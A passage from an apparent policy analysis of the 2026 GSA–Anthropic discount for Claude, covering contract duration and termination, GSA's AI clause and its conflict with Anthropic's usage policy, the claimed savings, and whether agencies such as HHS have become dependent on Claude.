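California's terms are better if both agreements treat the seat fee the same way. But if California still pays half the seat fee and GSA's buyers pay none, the example agency would save about $89,000 a year by ordering through GSA, even though GSA's percentage discount is smaller. A Californian department should ask for both quotes.

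The GSA route could also help bodies that California's state agreement leaves out. The agreement covers cities and counties, but it is unclear whether it covers public universities and school districts, which can use cooperative purchasing whether or not it does. The GSA route could also cover products that the state agreement does not. Anthropic says the federal discount covers the Claude API, while reports on the California agreement mention only "Claude".

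For a state with no agreement of its own, the comparison is simpler, because the alternative may be list price. The state could also use California's deal as a bargaining point. Anthropic gave California a larger headline discount than it gave the federal government four months later, so it is evidently willing to go above 40%.

### How long does it last?

Constantin reports that the agreement runs for 27 months, until 31 January 2029. That implies a start date of 1 November 2026, the day after the $1 offer ended, but Anthropic said on 27 October that agencies could already buy at the discount.

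| Agreement | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| $1 offer for Claude | 12 August 2025 | 10 August 2026, later moved to 31 October 2026 |
| 50% off ChatGPT | 1 October 2026 | 31 December 2028 |
| 40% off Claude | 1 November 2026 | 31 January 2029 |

The new agreement lasts more than twice as long as the one year GSA first announced for the $1 offer. It ends a month after OpenAI's, whose exact end date comes from GSA's catalogue, as reported by Bot Mutiny. If GSA again settles OpenAI's terms first, agencies will have some idea of what to expect for Claude, as they did in September 2026.

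The longer term makes planning easier, but the federal fiscal year begins in October, so the discount covers only the first four months of fiscal 2029. If the discount then lapsed and the example agency kept using Claude at list price, its token bill for that year would be about $267,000 instead of $185,000. Agencies normally begin preparing a budget more than a year ahead, so they will probably have to request the money before they know the price.

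The date also falls 11 days after the next president takes office. The current administration could agree to an extension before it leaves. Otherwise, new officials would have to decide whether to extend the agreement by their second week. OpenAI's agreement expires before the handover.

GSA may well move the date, as it did twice with the $1 offer.

### Orders that run past the end date

Neither GSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether an agency that signs a one-year order in December 2028 would pay the discounted price for the whole year or only until the end of January.

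Under an ordinary government contract, an order placed before the contract expires usually stays valid until the supplier has completed it, on the terms that applied when the agency signed. The $1 offer is a discouraging precedent, because Carahsoft told buyers that their access would end with it, but that offer was a promotional trial rather than a paid order.

Charging by the token complicates this, because an agency may place an order long before it uses the tokens. Anthropic could apply the discount according to the date of the order, the date of payment or the date of use. Agencies prepay for Claude for Government, so a buyer could load a large balance in January 2029 and spend it over the following year. Federal budget law limits this, since an agency generally can't use one year's money to stock up for the next year's needs. Anthropic may also set an expiry date on balances.

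An agency can avoid the problem by stating in its order which date applies. Otherwise, it should assume the discount ends on 31 January, when the price per token would rise by two-thirds.

### Can either side end it early?

Either side can probably end the agreement before January 2029, although GSA and Anthropic have not published its terms on this. Schedule contracts have traditionally let either side cancel with 30 days' written notice. The government can also normally end a commercial contract for its own convenience, as long as it pays for what it has already received. The January 2029 end date therefore limits how long the offer lasts, but probably doesn't guarantee supply until then.

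GSA has already ended one Claude agreement early, in February 2026. The judge who ruled against it still let agencies drop Claude for ordinary purchasing reasons.

Anthropic could presumably withdraw as well, or stop supplying the resellers. It has less reason to, because agencies now pay for what they use and it wants their business after 2029.

States have a weaker position than federal agencies. GSA's rules let it deny or limit their use of the schedule, for reasons that include a change in the schedule's terms. States could also lose the discount because of a dispute between Anthropic and the federal government. The president's February order did not apply to states, but they could no longer order through the schedule if GSA removed Anthropic from it again. California would be less exposed because it negotiated its half-price agreement directly with Anthropic, while the federal government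 was calling the company a supply-chain risk.

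## What conditions govern how agencies use Claude?

Agencies that use Claude have to follow the law, Anthropic's usage policy and their contracts. In autumn 2026, GSA finished a clause for its AI contracts that overrides a supplier's own policies where the two conflict. GSA first drafted the clause to let agencies use AI for any lawful purpose, but in June it narrowed that right to the work described in each order.

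### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, a week after it removed Claude from its contracts. The clause is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, where GSAR refers to GSA's purchasing regulations. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the draft to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

In its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA asked suppliers for an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also bar the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

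An AI company can restrict its model through contract terms, through filters that check requests and answers, or by training the model to refuse. GSA's draft would have overridden the contract terms and, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), also affected the filters. But GSA did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so Claude could still have refused the requests it was trained to refuse.

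The rest of the draft covered three main subjects:

- **Government data.** The government would own everything its staff typed in and everything the model produced. Suppliers could not train models on that data or use it for marketing. Their employees could read it only when strictly necessary to run the service or deal with an incident, and they had to log each case. When the contract ended, they had to delete the data and certify in writing that they had done so.
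- **Origin.** Suppliers could use only American AI systems, with no AI components that a foreign entity had developed or controlled.
- **Neutrality.** Suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to keep the AI truthful and nonpartisan. It must not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

An agency and its supplier could agree to change the licence and the data rules for an individual order, but not the rules on origin or neutrality.

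Claude would easily have met the main test of origin, since Anthropic is an American company. The limit on human access is harder to meet, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model comes with extra policies on data retention and safety review, and having a person read an agency's prompts to look for misuse may not be "strictly necessary" to run the service.

### What suppliers objected to

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that the draft overrode suppliers' safety policies. It also gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would have to guarantee that the maker of the underlying AI model obeyed the whole clause, even though the company had bought access to the model on standard, non-negotiable terms. Carahsoft would have been in a similar position when it sold Claude, although it has more bargaining power.

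Some critics shared the administration's aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a public comment, argued that the draft would undermine its own objectives and President Trump's AI policy. The draft was also hard to reconcile with GSA's published answers about OneGov, in which GSA promises to adopt commercial terms wherever possible and limit special government requirements to the essentials.

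GSA had planned to add the clause to schedule contracts that spring, but postponed this twice and published a revised draft on 17 June. The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also covered only the model's commercially available features, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Venable's list of the rights that came with the licence does not include the ban on refusals, which suggests that GSA dropped it.

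PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased start. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had other complaints, including about the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

### The version in force

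GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October, eight days before the Anthropic agreement. GSA adopted it through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations for a whole group of contracts without formal rulemaking. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, according to Will (2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

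| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the order | Probably the same as in June |
| Origin | American AI only | No control by foreign governments | Similar, with exceptions for open-source parts and fully open models |
| Neutrality | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | Same rule without the example | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
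| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The first entry in the last column is inferred from Will's account, which describes the changes GSA made after June in some detail and mentions none to the licence.

GSA softened the neutrality rule but made it easier for agencies to keep a model suspended, which no longer requires an unresolved performance problem. GSA can still run automated tests on a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other criteria it chooses. Suppliers therefore have an easier standard to meet, but less assurance that meeting it will keep their products in use.

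The supplier's financial risk is smaller than in March. If an agency ends an order because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. The 1,000-person agency in the earlier example, which spends $184,734 a year on Claude, could recover at most about $46,000 this way on a one-year order.

Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes answers more biased or less truthful, or that weakens the model's safety guardrails. GSA's March draft set the same deadline, alongside the ban on refusals. GSA evidently wanted to know when a supplier loosened its safeguards, even though it objected to safeguards that blocked lawful work.

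According to Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'*, the final clause relieved some people who had commented on the drafts, though they still worried about how it would work in practice.

### When the clause and Anthropic's policy conflict

Anthropic's usage policy restricts how customers may use Claude, though the company has relaxed its rules for some government customers. Even the Defense Department's looser terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so a civilian agency without an exception of its own presumably faces at least those two limits.

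Suppose the imaginary benefits agency wants to catch fraud by having Claude read every claimant's public social media posts each month and flag anyone who seems healthier or richer than their claim suggests. Suppose also that the agency's lawyers consider this legal but Anthropic considers it mass surveillance.

The wording of the March draft would have supported the agency, because its purpose was lawful, the licence covered that purpose, and the clause overrode Anthropic's policy.

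The final clause also takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But if GSA kept the June licence, there may be no conflict. For example, an agency whose order covers using Claude to summarise claim files would have no licence to monitor claimants with it. Anthropic's policy would still apply, and the agency would need a new or amended order for the monitoring, which the seller could refuse.

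An order that lists the monitoring as part of the work is a harder case. If the seller accepts the order, the clause probably prevails over the usage policy. Anthropic could reply that the licence covers only commercially available features, and that it doesn't offer this kind of monitoring to anyone. A court might accept that, but the agency would have a decent argument that the seller knowingly agreed to the work.

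The seller could well be a reseller rather than Anthropic. In that case, the reseller would have promised something Anthropic never agreed to provide, and the agency's claim would be against the reseller. Winning that claim would not make Claude do the work if its training led it to refuse. An agency planning an unusual use should describe it when asking for quotes and get Anthropic's written agreement before ordering.

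### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The Pentagon argues that the law, not a supplier, should limit what officials do, and that argument has some force for civilian agencies too. Congress and the courts oversee the benefits agency, and voters can remove the people who run it, but none of them has such control over Anthropic. If each AI company sets its own rules, the same lawful task may be allowed with one model and forbidden with another, and a company could change its rules after an agency has built its work around them.

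Anthropic's argument about surveillance is that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and the fraud scheme shows why this matters outside the military. At the discounted price, Sonnet 5.5 could read 10,000 tokens of posts from each of a million claimants for about $12,000. The same job would once have required so many investigators that no agency would have paid for it. Legislatures may not have prohibited reading posts on this scale because they never expected anyone to do it.

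The March draft would also have extended the "any lawful" right beyond federal agencies. GSA defined "Government" to include every body legally allowed to buy through it, including states and localities. A sheriff's office in a state with weak privacy rules, for example, would have received the same broad licence as the Treasury.

Elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide what the public should tolerate, but that claim is weakest on questions they haven't yet considered. The June licence is a sensible compromise because it requires the agency to state its purpose before it buys. The supplier can then decline the work at the start, and the agency can look for another model before it has built a system that depends on Claude.

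### Does the clause apply to the Anthropic agreement?

GSA announced in September that its agreement with OpenAI incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions". GSA issued the final clause more than two weeks later, so those terms may differ from the ones now in force.

It is unclear whether the Anthropic agreement contains the same commitment. Anthropic did not mention GSA's AI terms when it announced the deal.

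What Anthropic and GSA agreed in October may soon matter little for orders through the schedule. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product that handles government data, which plainly includes Claude. GSA planned to add it to the schedule's standard terms in a 6 November update. Once a reseller's contract contains the clause, it covers orders for Claude under that contract. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

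An agency that signs its own contract with Anthropic, outside the schedule, might not get these protections, because GSA wrote the clause for its own contracts. Such an agency should check its contract and, if the clause is missing, negotiate its own terms on data and permitted use.

### Price protection, reporting and review

OpenAI reportedly agreed to protect the government's price, report usage and savings to GSA, and review progress after a year. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any of these duties, and it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic agreed to them.

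But GSA's press release about OpenAI didn't mention these terms either, so Anthropic may have accepted similar ones without advertising them. The terms seem to be a recent addition to OneGov, since none of the 22 entries in GSA's August catalogue included them. That catalogue still listed both companies' $1 offers.

Without a price-protection duty, Anthropic could give a comparable customer a better discount and owe federal agencies nothing. Without a reporting duty, GSA would have to collect figures from each agency to learn how much Claude the government uses. Without a scheduled review, GSA might have no set time to ask for better terms before January 2029.

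Federal officials can probably find out which duties apply, because GSA keeps a discount sheet with the latest details of each OneGov agreement. Only government users can download the sheet.

### Help with putting Claude to work

Anthropic also promised a dedicated programme to help agencies implement Claude and get more out of it. It said its private customers commonly use such programmes, and that it would bring the same practices to government "in the coming weeks". It did not say what the programme would include, which agencies could join or whether they would have to pay.

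The $1 offer for Claude came with technical support, while OpenAI's agreement includes training and other resources to help agencies adopt ChatGPT. An agency that needs staff training should therefore ask for it in the order, with a date and a price.

An agency whose contract includes GSA's clause is entitled to some help in any case. If meeting the clause's requirements depends on how the agency sets up the model, the contractor has to provide guidance, documentation and the necessary technical features. At the benefits agency, that could mean showing administrators how to set up Claude to handle claimants' records as the clause requires. It would not include teaching case workers to write good requests.

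## How large are the savings, and do agencies become dependent on Claude?

Anthropic did not explain its estimate that the October 2026 agreement will save the government $1 billion. To save that much, agencies would probably have to spend far more on Claude than any published figure suggests. GSA has explained how it calculates its larger savings totals for OneGov, but its method compares a $1 product with the full commercial price, which few agencies would have paid. As for dependence, agencies dropped Claude within days when the president ordered them to, but less than eight months later the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) argued that no other product could meet its needs.

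### The $1 billion estimate

Anthropic wrote that the discounts "are estimated to save the government $1 billion", but didn't say who made the estimate, what period it covers or what price it used for comparison. It is also unclear whether "the government" includes states and cities. The estimate probably isn't GSA's, because Constantin cites GSA's release but credits the figure to Anthropic.

The simplest guess is that Anthropic measured the saving against list price over the full 27 months. A 40% discount saves $1 billion if agencies use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price and pay $1.5 billion for it, or about $56 million a month.

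The 1,000-person agency in the earlier example pays $184,734 a year. At that rate, spending $1.5 billion in 27 months would take about 3,600 such agencies, with 3.6 million employees in total. GSA counts only 3.5 million federal employees with access to any AI tool through OneGov. State and local buyers would add to the total, and so would heavier use. About 210,000 programmers like those in the example could spend $1.5 billion in the same period without any other users.

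Nobody has published a total for federal spending on Claude. Washington Technology found the State Department's $18,960 order and also mentions the Defense Department's July 2025 contract, which was for military work and had a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the Defense Department had spent all of that, it would cover less than four months at the implied rate. But past spending is a poor guide here, because many civilian agencies were paying $1.

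Spending could also start low and grow. The table shows three ways for agencies to reach $1.5 billion by the end of January 2029.

| Growth in spending | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $56 million | $56 million |
| Doubles every year | $24 million | $107 million |
| Grows 20-fold every year | $0.5 million | $332 million |

The last row uses the growth rate that Anthropic reports for civilian agencies over the past year. Its first-month figure of half a million dollars is plausible, but agencies would have to keep up that growth for more than two years while paying for every token, and would end up spending at a rate of $4 billion a year on one company's AI. I would not rule out the middle row, though $24 million in the first month looks high for agencies that had been paying a dollar.

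Anthropic may instead have measured savings against the old fee of $60 per user per month for Claude for Government. In that case, the example agency would save about $535,000 a year, and about 830 such agencies would be enough to reach $1 billion. The different starting price alone reduces the required number of users by more than three-quarters.

### How GSA calculates its totals

GSA's claimed savings from OneGov have risen quickly. The agency reported $1.1 billion in *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*, then $1.62 billion in August 2026, $1.68 billion in September and over $1.8 billion in October. AI agreements accounted for about $1.4 billion of the September total and about $1.6 billion, or nearly nine-tenths, of the October total. GSA has mostly offered AI at nominal prices.

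A GSA spokesperson described how the agency calculates savings in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA subtracts the price paid from the commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. It uses its own transaction records and adds savings reported by sellers where those records are lacking. GSA calls the result "estimated cost avoidance", meaning money that agencies would otherwise have spent.

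That is reasonable for a product that agencies would have bought anyway. The Department of Transportation needs email and document software whatever it costs, so a discount frees money for other uses. Google and Carahsoft executives said OneGov savings helped make possible the department's five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, FedScoop reported.

GSA's method works badly for a $1 chatbot. At $60 per user per month, Claude for Government would have cost $1.44 million a year for all 2,000 staff at the imaginary benefits agency, so the method gives a saving of almost exactly that amount. But if the agency would have bought only 100 accounts at full price, it avoided spending only $72,000 a year, and the method overstates the saving by a factor of 20. The other 1,900 accounts are worth something to the agency, but less than $60 a month each, or it would have bought them.

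It is unclear what quantity GSA uses to calculate savings when one dollar covers a whole agency. Dividing $1.4 billion by 3.5 million employees gives $400 each, about what seven months of Claude for Government would have cost. GSA may therefore have multiplied a commercial price by the number of people who could log in, whether or not they did. Birgit Smeltzer, who is in charge of IT products at GSA, has described the 3.4 million people covered by May as having "availability".

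Smeltzer thinks the total may be too low. She told a conference in August that some agencies had used OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts, and that GSA's figures don't include those savings, according to Robles. That could well be true, but those savings would have to be enormous to offset the problem with the $1 products.

Some observers distrusted GSA's savings figures from the start. Washington Technology's column *GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) pointed out that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, had overstated its savings from cancelled contracts. GSA has defended its own figures as "real, measurable results", according to GovExec (2026), but they mainly measure the size of the discount.

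The new pricing removes part of this problem, because an agency that pays 60% of the list price must value the product at least that much. But it creates an odd incentive, because GSA's method counts discounts on wasted usage as savings. If a programmer leaves Claude running all weekend by mistake and uses $10,000 worth of tokens at list price, the agency wastes $6,000 and the government's savings rise by $4,000 under GSA's method.

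### What do Anthropic's usage figures show?

Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. It also says that Claude for Government has about eight times as many weekly users as it did in February, and that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year.

Government use is clearly growing fast, but Anthropic gave no starting numbers. An eightfold rise could be from 500 people to 4,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. Both starting dates also make a large increase more likely. In October 2025 the $1 offer was less than three months old, and many agencies would still have been working on their security approvals. February 2026 ended with the president's ban, so if Anthropic counted users in the last days of that month, it did so while agencies were switching Claude off.

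Anthropic didn't define "organisation" or "usage" either. An organisation might be a whole department or an office with three accounts. If usage means tokens, it can rise much faster than the number of people, because a programmer with Claude Code may use hundreds of times as many tokens as someone who asks for an occasional summary. Since much of the growth came while agencies paid $1, it doesn't show how much Claude they will want at 60% of list price.

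Anthropic gives more detail about a four-week trial in Utah, where 34 developers in ten state agencies used Claude Code. It says 80% had it working within 30 minutes and 71% (about 24 people) reported saving at least 20 hours by the end. Twenty hours is an eighth of four 40-hour weeks.

The developers estimated their own savings, and Anthropic mentions no comparison group working without Claude. It is unclear how Utah picked the developers, but if they volunteered, they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Still, a programmer needs to save only a little time to cover the cost of Claude. Four weeks of the heavy use in the earlier example would cost $288 after the discount. If an hour of a developer's time costs the state $60, saving about five hours would cover that, a quarter of what most of them reported.

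Anthropic's other examples are individual successes. One state developer moved nearly 900 pieces of a software interface to a new framework in two days, a job planned to take a month. A state technology chief said their team had responded to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of two or three days. These cases suggest what Claude can do in good conditions, but Anthropic chose them for an announcement and had no reason to include any projects that failed.

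### How a $1 trial could lead to dependence

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist and associate dean at George Washington University, has made the main argument that these offers create dependence. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) sets out much of her argument.

The argument that agencies become dependent on Claude starts with the price. At $1, an agency has little reason to ask what the product will cost later, and neither GSA nor Anthropic had announced a price for the second year. Staff then build their work around the tool in ways that don't appear on a bill. They learn which instructions get good answers, save projects in it and connect it to their files, while managers write training and procedures for it.

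When the trial ends, the agency has to compare Claude's new price with a rival's price plus the cost of switching. Suppose a rival could do the example agency's work for $150,000 a year, compared with $184,734 for Claude. Switching would save about $78,000 in fees over 27 months. But if each of the 1,000 employees spent four hours learning the new tool, at $50 an hour, switching would cost $200,000, so it would make sense for the agency to stay. Switching would pay off over that period only if the rival were more than about $89,000 a year cheaper.

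Tokens are cheap compared with staff time, so a short period of retraining can cost more than a large percentage difference in token price would save. The figures are invented, but I think this is the best reason to take the argument seriously. It holds even if the agency can legally leave at any time and easily export all of its data.

Tillipman doubts that the deals create much technical lock-in, where one company's product won't work with another's, but she worries about habit. She told a webinar that most people stay with what they have because it is "such a pain to migrate", and that she would cry if somebody made her delete her own Claude account. Taking a tool away may also push staff towards unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

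Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about "buying-in", where a seller bids below cost and expects to recover the money later. Tillipman argues that the government has already lost its leverage because of the steep discounts. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, was more optimistic in December 2025. He expected sellers to base renewal prices on each agency's use and the seller's costs, which would at least make the prices transparent. But a seller can also use records of that use to identify which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

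So far, Anthropic does not seem to have exploited agencies' dependence on Claude. It offers the same 40% discount to an agency that has never used Claude as to one that relies on it every day, and government buyers pay less than private customers do. Anthropic could still raise its list price, but it would risk losing private customers too. For now, the more likely harm is that dependent agencies stop looking for something better.

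### What happened when agencies had to leave

The president's order to give up Claude in early 2026 tested how dependent agencies had become on it, and they managed the change quickly. HHS staff lost Claude within days but still had ChatGPT and Gemini. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, ran Gemini alongside Claude in its AI tool, Elsa, and announced that Gemini would become the main model, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*.

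Few agencies seem to have used even the six months allowed in Trump's post. An agency that couldn't function without Claude would have asked for more time, so this is evidence against the more alarming claims about dependence.

But an agency that leaves quickly can still lose work. One FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision "will basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts, and this employee considered Claude irreplaceable for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical programming. This is the account of one anonymous employee who plainly preferred Claude, and nobody seems to have measured how much work the agencies lost. Some of the training would also have carried over, because clearly written prompts usually work in Gemini too.

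The ban was also a poor test of ordinary switching, because agencies were obeying the president rather than deciding whether the move was worthwhile. Their behavior after GSA restored Claude in April is more informative. HHS staff had spent weeks on ChatGPT and Gemini, and the department could have stayed with them, but by October it had a Claude deployment that it was anxious to keep.

### The HHS contract

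On 19 October 2026, twelve days before the $1 offer ended, HHS gave notice that it intended to buy Claude from Anthropic without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that HHS described the purchase as a "limited continuity of services award" to cover the gap until it could hold a competition. *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) also connects the plan to the end of the $1 offer. The contract's value is unclear.

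HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Its reasons were that Claude is Anthropic's own model and that the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

This reasoning is circular, because if an agency defines its need as continuing to use Claude, only Claude can qualify. ChatGPT and Gemini also do the listed tasks, and in March HHS had told its staff to use those products instead. Tillipman told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be admitting its dependence. She summarised the reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going", which she said was not a normal justification. If switching had become too costly, she thought HHS had negotiated badly despite plenty of warnings.

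HHS has a better case for a short contract than for the claim that no other product would meet its needs. It had already moved its staff off Claude once that year. If it moved them again in November and Claude then won the competition, they would have to move a third time. GSA also made planning harder, because on 19 October it had not yet announced a price for Claude after the end of the month. But HHS had always known that the $1 offer was temporary, and federal rules generally don't accept poor planning as a reason to avoid competition.

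HHS plans to follow the interim award with a blanket purchase agreement (a standing arrangement for repeated orders) open to several AI companies. FedScoop couldn't establish whether the competition for it had begun. The interim contract will have done little harm if HHS holds that competition soon and gives rivals a fair chance, but repeated extensions of the contract would prove Tillipman right.

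### Can agencies still choose another supplier?

GSA replies that agencies choose their own products and must still compare suppliers for each order. The HHS notice shows how an agency can avoid that comparison by writing its requirement for one product.

Agencies can instead buy ChatGPT at half price or Gemini for 47 cents, and GSA's May catalogue also listed Microsoft's Copilot as free for the first year. This competition limits what Anthropic can charge, even to agencies that never switch. But an agency that left Claude for a nearly free product could end up in the same position again. Carahsoft tells Gemini's buyers that they must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends.

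USAi, GSA's shared platform, should make switching easier. Bracken reports that Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, complains that agencies have been "solving the same problems over and over" in separate pilots. GSA has already bought and tested the models on USAi, so an agency there can try another one without a new purchase or a long security approval, and its staff can use all the models in one place.

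Few people work that way yet. Only several thousand federal employees had used USAi by May 2026, according to GovExec, while GSA said its AI offers had reached about 3.4 million. Agencies also now have to pay for the platform. USAi does not protect them from another ban either, since GSA removed Claude from it on the day of the president's order.

The lack of a minimum order is more useful than it first appears. On its own it doesn't answer Tillipman, because she is concerned with habits and an agency can be dependent on a product without owing the seller anything. But paying by the token makes it cheap to keep a second supplier. With a fee per user, an agency that gives everyone both Claude and ChatGPT pays twice. When it pays only for tokens, it can send a tenth of its work to ChatGPT and pay Anthropic correspondingly less. Some of its staff would then always know how to use the alternative,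 and the agency could compare the two on its own files. (This doesn't work as well if Anthropic still charges a seat fee for Claude Enterprise.)

Contract terms could help too. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) credits GSA with trying to address weak exit rights and dependence on suppliers in its March draft, but thinks it put far too much into one clause. The final clause can make a supplier pay for removing its system, but only if the supplier broke the rules. An agency that switches because it found a better product has to pay for the move.
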